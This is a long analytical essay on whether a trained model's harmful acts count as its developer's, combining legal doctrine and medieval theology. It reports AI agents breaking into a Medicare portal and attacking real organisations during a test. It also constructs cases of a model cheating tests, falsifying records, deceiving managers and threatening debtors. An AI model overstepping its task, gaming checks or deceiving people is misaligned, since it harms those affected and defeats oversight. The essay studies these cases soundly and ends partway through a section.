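# When a trained model's conduct counts as its developer's act

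## The question, and how training shapes what a model does

When an artificial intelligence (AI) model does harm, people disagree about whether the act was the model's, that of the company that trained it, or both. Courts, regulators and the writers of incident reports all have to attribute the act to someone. Similar questions arose long before computing, when lawyers had to decide when a servant's act is the master's, and theologians when a creature's act is God's. They were not considering an agent whose habits a company had produced by training, so their answers need some testing before anyone applies them to an AI model.

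### One break-in, several descriptions

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent is a model that can use tools such as a web browser and work through a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had trained this one and was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to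 patients' records.

These facts are largely undisputed, yet people who accept them have named different actors. In ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the headline attributes the breach to the company, while the second paragraph describes "an OpenAI agent" infiltrating the portal. OpenAI said "our models took actions we did not intend", acknowledging the models as its own but distancing itself from their actions. In SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke of "an artificial intelligence agent" that had infiltrated a government website. A photo caption in The Queenslander's *‘Unacceptable’: OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website* (2026) doesn't mention the company. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the data to something behind a low fence. He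 said the agent had "scaled the fence" and "It wasn't asked to." He also called the incident a warning about technology that companies develop without safeguards, so he evidently saw no conflict between attributing the act to the agent and holding its makers at fault.

The legal response contains the same tension. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a government review recommended that officials explore a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company that develops a model which engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm." Under that wording, the harmful conduct is the model's, and the company's crime is failing to prevent it. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, instead compared the model to a gun, saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know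 the computer was loaded". People usually attribute a shooting to a person rather than to the gun, so his comparison suggests that the model's conduct is a person's act.

In the Medicare incident, one company both trained and ran the model, but in a British incident in July 2026, different organisations did so. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise with access to the open internet and the models' safety filters switched off. Some agents targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) treats these as the agents' actions, most of them by a model from the company Anthropic, and concedes that the institute's own test design partly enabled them. The Record, a news outlet, wrote of an agent "built by Anthropic" that acted "without human instruction". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) instead wrote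 that it was the institute "who accidentally attacked other companies".

### Cause, attribution, blame and liability

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the speakers are answering different questions: who caused the harm, whose act it was, who is to blame, and who must pay or face some other legal penalty. These four questions can have different answers even in an ordinary accident.

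Suppose a florist's driver is backing a van out of a yard, and a passer-by waves him on as a joke, although a parked car is in the way. The driver trusts the wave, does not check his mirror and dents the car. The driver, the passer-by and the florist who sent the van out all helped to cause the damage, but reversing into the car was the driver's act. Most of the blame belongs to the passer-by and some to the driver. The florist did nothing wrong but may well have to pay, because in many legal systems an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness on the job. Lawyers use the term vicarious liability for this kind of legal liability, where someone answers for another's wrong without being at fault.

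Suppose instead that the florist has a grudge against the car's owner and tells the driver to ram it. The van moves exactly as before, but many people would now say that the florist damaged the car, or that the florist and the driver did it together. This judgment about whose act it was is called attribution, and it is the main subject of what follows.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a similar classification for AI systems from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. It distinguishes causal responsibility, the duties that come with a role, legal liability, and moral responsibility. It divides moral responsibility into being the author of an occurrence ("attributability") and deserving blame or sanction for it ("accountability"). A party counts as a cause if what it did was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together were sufficient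 for the result. A developer's training of a model will nearly always meet this test, so the remark that OpenAI caused the Medicare breach is true but does little to settle whether OpenAI was the breach's author, is liable for it, or deserves blame. A party must be a cause to be liable or to be an author, and must be an author to deserve blame, but meeting one condition never guarantees the next.

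People still infer one kind of responsibility from another. Porter and colleagues cite guidance from NHS England that advises investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause", because readers take it to imply blame. Legal liability is also a poor guide to the other kinds of responsibility. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures.

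Their scheme is too narrow for this report in one respect. It requires control and foresight for authorship, so a developer who could not reasonably have foreseen a harm is not its author. Several accounts in later sections deny this. It is better to use "attribution" only for the judgment that an act is a given party's act, and to leave open what makes that judgment correct. Blame can then be treated as a separate question, which includes the worry about responsibility gaps. A responsibility gap arises when it seems fitting to blame someone for a harm although nobody meets the conditions for blame.

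### How a model gets its behaviour

A conventional program follows instructions that somebody wrote. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an algorithm sets by processing data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes this process in stages.

In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples. A language model is trained to predict the next fragment of a text. When it predicts poorly, the algorithm slightly adjusts its weights so that it would make a similar prediction better. After weeks or months, the model has learned grammar, many facts and how people write, including how they flatter, bluff and sell.

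Next the developer fine-tunes the model, training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. This makes the model's output resemble the examples.

Reinforcement learning uses scores. The model produces an output, a person or an automatic check scores it, and the algorithm alters the weights so that high-scoring outputs become likelier. The score may reflect what human reviewers prefer. For mathematics and programming it often comes from a mechanical check, for instance whether a piece of code passes its tests. In the simplest textbook version, the change in the weights after one output is:

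Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log pθ(y | x)

Here x is the task, y is the output, θ is the model's weights, and pθ(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y when given x. R is the reward, and α is a small number that sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction in which the weights must move to make y more probable. A positive reward moves them that way, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way. The formula includes the reward but not the developer's reasons for giving it. This matters for attribution, and it is also true of the more elaborate methods that developers actually use. If an output earned a high reward because it fooled the check, the update makes fooling the check more likely.

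Developers typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Whoever then deploys the model writes standing instructions for it, connects it to tools such as a browser, a database or an email account, and often adds software that lets it plan and act over many steps. These decisions matter a good deal, because the same weights could not have broken into anything without an internet connection.

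The developer is the organisation that trains a model and chooses its data, rewards and tests. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model to use and gives it instructions, tools and access. The user is whoever brings it tasks within the deployer's set-up, such as a customer typing into a shop's chat window. One organisation can hold several of these roles, as OpenAI did in the Medicare incident. In the British tests, Anthropic and OpenAI were the developers and AISI was the deployer. Different companies often hold these roles in commercial use too, as when one company builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model counts as the developer of the altered version.

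### Why a reward is neither an order nor a line of code

A shop might want software to deal with customers who ask about late refunds. A programmer could write a rule that displays "five working days" if a refund is pending. A deployer could instruct a trained model to tell customers that refunds take five working days. Or a developer could train a model by rewarding it whenever a customer stops asking.

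The rule is written in the program's code. If the message is false, anyone with access to the program can find the line responsible and, usually, the person who wrote it. The instruction can also be read and judged, but it depends on a model that can already respond to instructions, and that model may follow it badly or refuse. It also applies only to conversations in which the deployer includes it.

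The reward contains nothing about refunds or five days. It strengthens whatever made the customer stop asking, which might be a clear answer, an invented date, or a tone that wears people down until they give up. The developer may learn which it was only by watching the model afterwards. Training leaves a disposition in the weights, a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. It is present in every later use, including situations on which nobody has given any instruction, and it affects how the model responds to the instructions it does receive. A training choice, meaning a decision about data, rewards, stages of training or testing that affects how a model behaves, can therefore shape thousands of acts without describing any of them.

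A developer has less control over a model's particular act than a programmer has over a program's, because the developer did not specify the act and often could not have predicted it. Porter and colleagues call such systems "under-specified" for this reason. But a developer has much more control over the agent than an employer does. Employers hire people whose characters were largely settled before they arrived, while a developer produces the model's tendencies and can repeatedly test and adjust them before release. Both comparisons are accurate within limits, but the first inclines people to say that the model did it, and the second inclines them to say that the developer did.

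### The four cases

Real incidents are hard to use as tests of a theory of attribution, because outsiders seldom know what the developer rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed. News accounts of the Medicare break-in describe the agent's task and its missing safeguards but include almost nothing about its training. Four constructed cases avoid this problem by stipulating the facts.

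In the sales case, a developer trains an assistant to sell the developer's own products. The developer wants sales, knows that misleading customers will bring them, and gives higher rewards to conversations in which the assistant misleads. Once the assistant is in use, nobody tells it to mislead customers. It falsely assures a customer that a warranty covers water damage, and the customer buys.

The developer in the shortcut case wants no such thing. It rewards a coding model for passing automatic tests, and the model learns to cheat when it cannot solve a problem, by writing code that only produces the answer the test looks for. The developer uses this reward even though published work has warned that rewards like it teach cheating. A customer later deploys the model to keep its records. When the totals don't agree, the model falsifies entries until they do. Real models are known to do at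 least the cheating. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, evaluators at the research organisation METR report more than 100 model solutions that they judged to be cheating, not counting tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

In the surprise case, a careful developer trains its model against deception, tests it in every kind of situation that its staff and outside experts can think of, and releases it only when the results are clean. A warehouse company deploys the model. One night two managers of equal rank send it incompatible orders about a product recall, and it tells each of them that it has carried out their order. Because of this, contaminated goods go out. Nobody had thought of that situation, but the developer had tested for deception in general, so whether the developer foresaw the harm depends on how broadly one describes the harm.

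In the retraining case, a developer publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. A debt-collection firm downloads them and fine-tunes the model on transcripts of its harshest collectors. The new version threatens a debtor with arrest, which the original does not do on the same task. The original's developer took no part in the fine-tuning and could not stop it, since nobody can recall weights after an open release, but it did choose to release them.

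No one orders the harmful act in any of these cases. The cases differ in whether the developer wanted the disposition, whether it had warning, how much care it took, and whether another company changed the model afterwards. Each account in the following sections has to determine whose act it was when the model lied about the warranty, falsified the entries, deceived the managers or threatened the debtor. An account that cannot distinguish the sales case from the surprise case is too coarse to be much use. An account that absolves the developer in the sales case because the words came from the model needs a very strong justification.

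## Acting through another: proxies, innocent agents and intervening choices

In the sales case, nobody at the company spoke to the customer or knew the conversation was happening. So if the company misled the customer, it must have done so through the model. Derivative agency, which means acting through what another agent or thing does, is ordinary.

Acting through another takes at least three forms. A poacher who sets a snare and goes home acts through a thing. A thief who sends stolen goods by courier, saying the box contains books, acts through a person who does not know the goods are stolen. A client whose lawyer signs a contract for her acts through a person who knows what they are doing and whom she has authorised. A trained model resembles the snare, the courier and the lawyer in different respects, and the conditions for acting through each are different.

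### Authorised proxies

In *Collective actions and secondary actions*, the philosopher David Copp (1979) called an action secondary when we attribute it to one agent on the basis of what another agent did. If a lawyer with the right authority signs a lease for a client, the client has leased the flat. On Copp's account, the signing in those circumstances constitutes the leasing rather than causing it.

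Kirk Ludwig worked out a fuller theory in a 2014 article on proxy agency in collective action. In a later handbook chapter, *Proxy Agency* (2017), Ludwig defines proxy agency as one person or group doing something that counts, under appropriate conditions, as another's having done something. When a corporation's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, the corporation files for bankruptcy. When the US Senate ratifies a treaty, the United States enters into it. These conditions concern roles. A spokesperson's words count as the company's announcement because the company gave her that job and the audience accepts that she holds it. The same words from an employee without that role would not count as the company's announcement.

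*Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) builds on Ludwig and objects to Copp. It argues that the lawyer's signing is only half of the client's action, and that the client's authorising the lawyer is the other half. Authorisation transfers a power that the principal, the person for whom the proxy acts, already has, so nobody can authorise an estate agent to sell someone else's house. If the proxy goes beyond the power transferred, the principal is not the author of the result.

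Models fit this account badly. A proxy has to be an agent that can accept a role, and Garcia-Godinez denies that a dog can be its owner's proxy. Even if a model could accept a role, a developer has no right to defraud customers and so cannot transfer one. Garcia-Godinez accepts this consequence for people too. If Brian kills Scott on someone's orders, whoever gave the orders has not killed Scott by proxy. The careful developer in the surprise case also never gave its model any authority to deceive.

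Under proxy agency, the harmful act therefore doesn't count as the developer's in any of the four cases, even the one where the developer wanted customers misled. That would be a bad result if proxies were the only way to act through another, but Garcia-Godinez is analysing legitimate authority, which someone who does wrong through another seldom relies on.

### Innocent agents

A man who wants a hospital patient dead fills the patient's medicine bottle with poison, and a nurse who has no reason to suspect anything gives the usual dose. The nurse is not a murderer. Criminal lawyers call her an innocent agent, meaning someone who is used to commit an offence but is not responsible for it. The man is guilty of murder just as if he had given the dose himself, a point Williams (1992) insists on in *Innocent Agency and Causation*. The doctrine makes him the perpetrator rather than an accessory,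 because the nurse committed no crime to which he could be an accessory.

Hypnosis or drugs, as well as ignorance, can make someone an innocent agent. *Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry by the legal philosopher John Gardner, discusses a government department that takes young offenders on an outing to the seaside, where they vandalise some yachts. In a civil claim for damages, a court may hold the department directly responsible because the vandalism was predictable. A criminal court would treat the department as an accomplice at most, unless the department had turned the offenders into innocent agents. It could do so by tricking them into thinking that somebody wanted the yachts wrecked, or by hypnotising or drugging them to make them more aggressive.

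Training is more like the drug than the poisoned bottle, because a drug, like a reward, changes inclinations without specifying the act that follows.

Gardner's entry also covers acting through objects. Someone who kills with a spring-gun, a firearm that goes off when a passer-by touches a wire, has killed directly, even if the mechanism leaves something to chance, like a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers. So a developer's inability to predict a model's next output does not by itself stop the output from being the developer's doing.

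Some lawyers would treat the nurse's case as one of complicity. Alldridge (1990), in *Innocent Agency*, sets out a broad theory of complicity on which a court can convict an accessory even if it cannot convict the perpetrator, provided that the perpetrator did what the law forbids. On this theory, the poisoning is the nurse's wrongful act, for which she has an excuse, and the man is guilty as her accessory. Replying to Williams in *Common Sense Innocent Agency and Causation* (1992), Alldridge argued that existing law already deals with complicity without needing a doctrine of innocent agency.

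The disagreement matters in practice when the intermediary is a model. If the broad theory applied, the false assurance about the warranty would be the model's act, and the developer would be an accessory to it. But that theory requires an intermediary who did what the law forbids, and present law binds people and bodies such as companies, not software. Williams's version doesn't require the intermediary to be a wrongdoer, so it applies more easily to models.

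### Free choices that break the chain

Now suppose that the nurse notices the poison, realises what the man is planning, and gives the dose anyway because she hates the patient. The man may be guilty of attempted murder, but most people would say that the nurse killed the patient. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the principle behind this judgment in *Causation in the Law* (1959). If someone makes a free, deliberate and informed choice to exploit a situation that another person created, and the two are not acting in concert, that choice normally relieves the person who created the situation of responsibility for the result. Lawyers call such a choice a *novus actus interveniens* (a new intervening act) and say that it breaks the chain of causation.

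The phrase is a metaphor. The man's bottle remains a cause of the death in the weak sense that it was a necessary part of what happened. *Causation in the Law*, Honoré's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that the best explanation of an event usually picks out something abnormal or a deliberate act aimed at the result. Once people find such an act, they stop tracing the result further back.

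English courts apply the principle strictly. The House of Lords considered whether someone who supplies a drug is guilty of manslaughter if the buyer injects it and dies. Its answer, quoted in a Court of Appeal judgment on The National Archives website, was "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never." The Lords also disapproved of the earlier conviction of a man named Rogers, who had held a belt round a friend's arm as a tourniquet while the friend injected himself. They thought that even this did not make the death Rogers's doing.

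Wanting and predicting a result are not enough either to make another person's act one's own. The philosopher Blomberg imagines that Stringer, who wants Mouzone dead, truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved. Omar freely decides on revenge and shoots Mouzone, as Stringer predicted. Blomberg knows of no legal system in which Stringer would be guilty of anything. If Stringer had lied, Omar's choice would not have been fully informed, and the case would be harder.

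A free choice normally breaks the chain of causation, so the law needs another way to reach people who deliberately help criminals. Sanford Kadish explained the law of complicity this way in an influential article, "Complicity, Cause and Blame" (1985). On his view, as Capps summarises it in a dissertation on complicity, a person has not committed a crime if their conduct leads to the harm through another agent's voluntary action. Someone who hires a killer is therefore guilty as an accomplice and has not, strictly speaking, done the killing.

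The principle has some support from psychology. Summers's *Commonsense Causation in the Law* reviews psychological experiments and finds that ordinary causal judgments do depend on abnormality and choice, as Hart and Honoré thought. Critics reply that a rule for finding good explanations may not be a good rule for assigning responsibility, and that the principle is too vague to settle hard cases. Honoré defends it by arguing that without some such limit, people would have no achievements or failures of their own. A student's exam pass, for example, would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctors who made it possible.

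The defence of an intervening choice applies to choices made by beings whose successes and failures it makes sense to keep separate from those of others. A model's own choices therefore do not protect its developer unless the model is such a being. The defence may well protect the developer when another person, such as a deployer or a company that retrains the model, makes an informed choice after the training and before the harm.

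### The argument from the non-responsible intermediary

These doctrines suggest a short argument that whatever a model does is its developer's act:

1. A model is not a responsible agent.
2. What someone does through an intermediary that is not a responsible agent is that person's own act.
3. So a model's conduct is its developer's act.

The argument would explain why Tony Burke's comparison of a model to a loaded gun seems apt. It would also make attribution very simple, since nobody would need to know what the developer wanted or how careful the developer had been.

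Philosophers dispute whether a model could be a responsible agent, but no criminal court treats one as such today, so the first premise can stand for now. Even if the model in the sales case were a responsible agent, its developer would still bear serious responsibility as an accomplice to the deception, much like a person who hires a killer.

The second premise is true only because of the words "does through". Suppose that a nursery teacher takes toddlers to the park and one of them throws a stone through a window. The toddler is not a responsible agent, and the teacher brought him there and perhaps should have been watching him more closely. But we would not say that the teacher broke the window through the toddler, because the teacher wasn't using him to break windows. Williams restricts the doctrine in the same way, applying it only where we can regard the innocent agent's act as the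 instigator's. We therefore cannot use the doctrine to prove that an act is the instigator's, because we have to settle that before we can apply it.

The conclusion does not follow without the further premise that a developer uses its model to do whatever the model does, and that premise is false. In the shortcut case, the customer was using the model to keep records, and neither the customer nor the developer was using it to falsify them. The poisoner did use the nurse to kill, because he arranged for her to give the dose so that the patient would die. The main objection to the argument is that innocent agency, in its standard form, requires the person in the background to intend the offence.

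The intention does not have to match what happens in every detail. The developer in the sales case never thought about water damage, but someone who sets a spring-gun need not know who will touch the wire. Garcia-Godinez makes a related point about proxies, drawing on the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that an action is intentional only under some descriptions. If a company authorises a spokesperson to announce a policy and she does so in insulting language, the announcement is the company's but the insults may not be. The developer wanted customers misled, and the lie about the warranty was one way of misleading them. If the assistant had instead threatened to publish the customer's address, the developer could fairly say that it had not been using the model for that.

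A defensible version of the second premise would therefore be that when someone intentionally brings about a result through an intermediary that is not a responsible agent, bringing it about is that person's own act. This version covers far less of what models do than the original premise.

### When recklessness is enough

Requiring intention may seem too lenient. A court may convict a man of manslaughter if he races through a town and kills a pedestrian, even though he did not mean to kill anyone. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) asks why the law accepts recklessness, and sometimes mere negligence, when people cause harm themselves, but generally insists on intention when they help someone else commit a crime. Recklessness here means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Negligence means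 failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed.

One possible explanation is that a reckless helper is less culpable than the criminal. Kadish replies with an example adapted from Williams, in which a father lends his car keys to a son he knows is a wild and incompetent driver, and the son drives recklessly and kills someone. In Williams's version the son only goes joyriding, and Williams objected that being reckless with keys is not reckless driving. Kadish answers that the father risked exactly the kind of driving that followed, so he was reckless in the way that manslaughter requires. Another explanation is that people could not go about their business if they had to worry about other people's crimes. Kadish thinks that a strict definition of recklessness would resolve most of this concern, since "People aren't all that unpredictable."

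Kadish finally accepts an ethic of individualism as the explanation. Under this ethic, a harm counts as mine if I cause it, but a harm that someone else causes with my help counts as mine only if I helped on purpose. He considers this ethic deeply ingrained but questionable.

The ethic applies only when someone else is responsible for the harm. If a model is not a responsible agent, there is no one to hold responsible in the developer's place, and the reason for requiring intention disappears. The ordinary rule for harms that people cause then applies, and under it recklessness can be enough. A developer in the shortcut case cannot consistently call the model a mere tool and also claim the protection that the law gives to people whose help someone else abused.

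But a developer's recklessness does not make every description of the harm true of the developer. Kadish imagines a bedridden employee who needs some papers from his employer's safe and gives a known burglar the combination, knowing that the burglar might come back for the cash. If the burglar does, the employee has not committed burglary himself, because burglary requires an intention to steal and he only risked a burglary by someone else.

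A California case in Kadish's article is a closer analogy to training with rewards. Luparello told his associates to get information from a man "at any cost". They failed, and one of them waited outside the man's house and shot him dead. A court upheld Luparello's conviction for first-degree murder because the killing was a foreseeable result of the assault he had encouraged. Kadish objects that Luparello neither planned nor intended a killing, and argues that recklessness should support convictions only for crimes of recklessness, such as manslaughter. An instruction to get something at any cost leaves the means open, as does a reward that depends only on results. The person who gives such an instruction may be answerable for terrible means they did not choose.

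Ordinary verbs follow the same division. A person can kill, injure or damage without meaning to, but cannot lie, falsify or threaten without some purpose. A reckless developer may therefore have damaged a customer's accounts without having falsified them. An accuser who says that a company committed fraud through its model needs evidence of what the company wanted, but evidence of what it knew and disregarded may be enough to show that it ruined someone's records.

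### Verdicts on the four cases

In the sales case, the developer misled the customer. It wanted customers misled, rewarded the model for misleading them, and deployed it to deal with them. Nobody made an informed choice in between, since the customer bought the product because of the lie. The developer used the model roughly as the poisoner used the nurse, though to tell an indefinite number of lies rather than to give a single dose.

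The shortcut case depends on what the developer knew. It was probably reckless if its staff had read the published warnings and used the reward anyway without good reason, and at most negligent if they had not read them. Many lawyers also hold that people are responsible only for the type of harm that their conduct made more likely, but the type can be hard to define. In an example from Honoré's entry, someone blocks a path and forces a walker to go along a canal, where a stranger pushes the walker in. It is unclear whether this is the risk of falling into the canal or a different one. The developer could similarly argue that it risked cheating on programming tests, not false accounts. This is unconvincing if the warning was that models would learn to satisfy a check without doing the work, because falsifying entries until the totals agree is an example of that. The customer's decision to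 deploy the model was ordinary use and does not break the causal chain. The damage to the records is then the developer's act if it was reckless, and arguably even if it was only negligent, just as a careless driver can damage a car. The falsifying is not the developer's act, and the model is the only candidate for having done it.

In the surprise case, the developer did not deceive the managers or send out the contaminated goods. It neither wanted deception nor disregarded a known risk of it, and its tests were as thorough as anyone could expect. A person can do something without being at fault, as when a driver's tyre bursts and she hits the car in front, but she is moving the car at that moment. The developer had finished its work long before that night, and without a purpose or a fault to connect it with the events, it is one necessary contributor among many, along with the warehouse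 company and the two managers. Under some theories of responsibility, the producer of a dangerous thing is responsible for what the thing does, however careful the producer was. Those theories concern who pays, and a company can owe compensation for something it did not do.

In the retraining case, the debt-collection firm's informed choice breaks the causal chain between the original developer and the threat. If the firm's transcripts were full of threats and it wanted the model to make more of them, the threat of arrest is the firm's act, just as the lie in the sales case is that developer's act. If the firm wanted firmness and ignored an obvious risk of threats, its position is closer to the shortcut case. The original developer supplied an opportunity. Kadish sees a case for punishing some people who do so recklessly, such as a police officer who leaves a gun in a playground, though he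 would not extend the criminal law that far in practice. He also mentions a proposal to punish only help that "substantially facilitates" the crime, which would exclude help that the criminal could easily have found elsewhere. Under that proposal, it would matter whether the firm could have downloaded a similar model from another company. But even if the original developer was reckless in publishing the weights, it would only have helped the firm, and the threat to the debtor would still be the firm's act.

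## First and secondary causes: how theologians divided one act between two agents

The nurse, the burglar and the reckless son in the lawyers' examples all had characters of their own before anyone used them. A model has no earlier history of that kind, because its developer made it. Nobody makes people in that way, so criminal law offers little guidance about making an agent.

Jews, Christians and Muslims have traditionally believed that God created every agent, and most medieval thinkers added that God continuously keeps each one in existence. If so, it is hard to see how any act could belong to a creature alone. The difficulty is greatest with sins. If making and sustaining a murderer gives God a share in the murder, God seems to have done wrong. If it does not, something happens that God did not bring about, which many believers thought would make God less than sovereign.

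Theologians called God the first cause. A secondary cause is a created thing that truly causes effects while depending on God. Theologians disagreed about whether secondary causes exist and, if they do, how a creature and God share an act.

### Who burns the cotton

The standard example comes from the *Incoherence of the Philosophers* (English translation 1963) by al-Ghazali, a Persian theologian who died in 1111. A piece of cotton touches a flame and burns, and there are three theories of what burned it.

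According to occasionalism, God burned the cotton and the flame did nothing. Alfred Freddoso's *Medieval Aristotelianism and the Case against Secondary Causation in Nature* (1988) takes al-Ghazali and Nicolas Malebranche as representatives of this view. The flame counts as a cause only in the thin sense that God would not have burned the cotton in the same way without it. God could just as easily have decided to chill whatever touches a flame, and the flame would then have been a cause of cold in the same sense. Occasionalists seldom extended this to human choices. Freddoso knows of no important occasionalist who meant to deny that people choose freely, and even Malebranche was unwilling to make God the only active cause of sins.

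Mere conservation is the theory that God made the flame and keeps it and its heat in existence, but the flame alone is the immediate cause of the burning. God is a remote cause. As Freddoso (1991) explains, the action is in a straightforward sense the flame's own and not God's. Durandus of Saint-Pourçain, a Dominican theologian and later a bishop, defended this theory in the early fourteenth century, though very few others accepted it.

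Most medieval theologians preferred concurrence, the view that God and the flame burn the cotton together in a single action. Thomas Aquinas held a version of it in the thirteenth century, as did the Spanish Jesuits Francisco Suárez and Luis de Molina in the sixteenth. The flame has real powers but can do nothing with them unless God acts too. In *Introduction to the Problem of Free Will and Divine Causality* (2013), Freddoso explains that concurrentists attribute the existence of any effect mainly to God, and attribute its specific kind and any defects mainly to the creature.

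All three theories predict the same result when something burns, so Suárez and Molina brought out the difference with a story from the Book of Daniel, in which soldiers throw three young men into a furnace. The fire kills the soldiers but leaves the young men unharmed. If mere conservation is true, the fire could have burned the men by itself, so God must have shielded them or made their flesh resistant. Under concurrence, God only had to refrain from acting with the fire. The two Jesuits thought it beneath God to have to obstruct something he had created. Freddoso finds this a powerful argument, though he sees no easy way to convince someone who disagrees.

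Durandus thought concurrence was impossible. Solère (2024) sets out Durandus's argument in *Durand of Saint-Pourçain's Refutation of Concurrentism*. Two agents can perform the same action if one acts only remotely, through the other, or if each supplies part of what is needed, like two men pulling a ship. For both to be complete and immediate causes, they would have to share a single power, as Christians believe the Father and the Son do within the Trinity. Since God is never a partial cause and does not share his power with a flame, Durandus concluded that God must be a remote cause.

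Durandus's first option describes a developer well. Training ends before the model acts, and the developer influences the act only through the dispositions that training left behind. The company that runs the model is in a position more like concurrence, because every word of output takes fresh computation on its machines, and it can prevent the next word by withholding that computation. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is both a remote cause through training and an immediate one through computing. When someone else downloads the weights, the developer does not even keep the model in existence, so it is less involved in the model's later acts than Durandus's God is in the flame's.

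### The servant, the pilot and the limp

Under the doctrine of concurrence, God has an immediate part in everything creatures do, including their crimes. Aquinas argued that this does not make God a cause of sin (*Summa Theologiae*, in the question New Advent titles *The external causes of sin*).

Aquinas considers the objection that the cause of a cause is also the cause of its effect. God causes free will, and free will causes sin, so God causes sin. People reason the same way about AI when they argue that a developer must have done whatever its model did, because the developer made the model. Aquinas replies that the principle holds only while the intermediate cause acts under the direction of the first. If a servant disobeys his master's orders, we do not ascribe the act to the master. A sinner likewise acts against God's commandment, so the sin is not ascribed to God.

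God might still be at fault for failing to step in. Aquinas accepts that a person can cause someone else's sin either directly, by inclining the other's will towards it, or indirectly, by not preventing it. For the indirect case he cites Ezekiel, where God says that a watchman who fails to warn the wicked will answer for their blood. God could give every sinner enough help to avoid sinning, and does not. Aquinas replies that we blame a shipwreck on the pilot's failure to steer only if he stopped steering while "able and bound to steer". He argues that God withholds help in accordance with his wisdom and justice, and so has not failed to do anything he was bound to do.

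Aquinas still has to explain God's part in the sinful act. When a man limps, he says, the power that moves his body produces all the movement, but the limp comes from his crooked leg. God likewise causes whatever being and action there is in a sinful act, while the human will causes the defect that makes it a sin. In *The Cause of Evil*, another question of the *Summa*, Aquinas notes that the defect can also lie in the moving power, as when small children move badly because that power is weak. The argument therefore clears God only because Aquinas takes it as established that God has no defects.

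Molina supports the same conclusion differently. In *Disputation 27* of his *Concordia*, he argues that God's contribution to an act is indifferent, meaning that it would suit a very different act equally well. A man sins if he consents to sex with a woman he has not married, but Molina thinks the same act of consent, drawing on the same powers, would have been good if they had been married. God's contribution therefore cannot be what makes the act sinful.

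Durandus found such defences unconvincing. He argued that the wrongness of adultery is part of the action, so anyone who knowingly helps to cause the action also helps to cause its wrongness. Sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm want only to save their lives, but they still choose to lose the cargo. According to Solère, Durandus held an agent responsible for a wrongful act if three conditions were met: the defect came from the agent and not from faulty material, the agent could have avoided the act, and the agent was not acting in ignorance it could not have overcome. If God were an immediate cause of adultery, he would meet all three. The young Leibniz made a similar complaint in the 1670s. He wrote that a father of triplets cannot accept that he caused the children but deny that he caused their number to be odd. Leibniz later moved closer to the traditional defence.

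Molina and Durandus may each be right about a different kind of contribution. An electricity company contributes to every computer fraud its customers commit, but the same current would have powered honest work, and nobody thinks the company has defrauded anyone. Running a model is often like this, since the same servers would have computed a true statement about the warranty. Training is not indifferent in Molina's sense. In the sales case, the developer's rewards made misleading answers more likely than honest ones, so the developer contributed specifically to what was wrong with the act.

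### The saw and the smith

To explain how one action can come from both God and a creature, Aquinas compared creatures to tools. He held that a tool has two actions. A saw's own action is to cut wood, which it does because it has sharp teeth. When a carpenter uses it, the same cutting also makes a bench, which no saw could do by itself. In Solère's example, a knife moved by a hand can slice bread with only its own power to cut. Carving words into wood also takes a mind, because neither the blade nor its movement explains why the cuts form letters. The knife still makes every cut, and it would be wrong to say that the mind carved some of the letters and the knife carved the rest.

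A tool's properties affect the result. Freddoso remarks that his paper is in black ink rather than red because of his pen. A bad tool can also spoil a good craftsman's work, and Aquinas uses this example, like that of the limp, to show that a flawed result does not prove a flaw in whoever directed the work.

His successors argued about how far the comparison applies to people. Sixteenth-century Dominicans held that God moves the human will to its choice, gently and without destroying its freedom. The Jesuits thought this turned the will into something like a hammer. They said that God acts with the will, not on it. Freddoso illustrates their view with two men lifting a refrigerator that neither could lift alone. He then gives the Dominican answer that each man is too weak for the job, whereas God and the creature each have sufficient power within their own orders of causality. In 1607 Pope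 Paul V forbade the two sides to call each other's views heretical. He promised a ruling at a suitable time, but none has been issued.

A deployer that gives a model tasks and tools is a fairly good match for the carpenter. The model's fluency belongs to it as sharpness belongs to the saw, and the deployer uses that fluency to sell insurance or keep accounts. But Aquinas's carpenter did not make his saw. If a cut comes out ragged because the teeth are bent, the defect is in the saw, and we would naturally ask next whether the smith forged it badly. Aquinas has no separate smith because God is both maker and user, which is why the objection about the cause of a cause was so pressing for him. A developer makes the model, as the smith makes the saw, and often deploys it as well.

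### Acquired acts and generated effects

Muslim theologians were arguing about the same problem long before Aquinas. The Mu'tazilites, a rationalist school that emerged in the ninth century, held that God would be unjust to punish and reward people for their acts unless people were the source of those acts.

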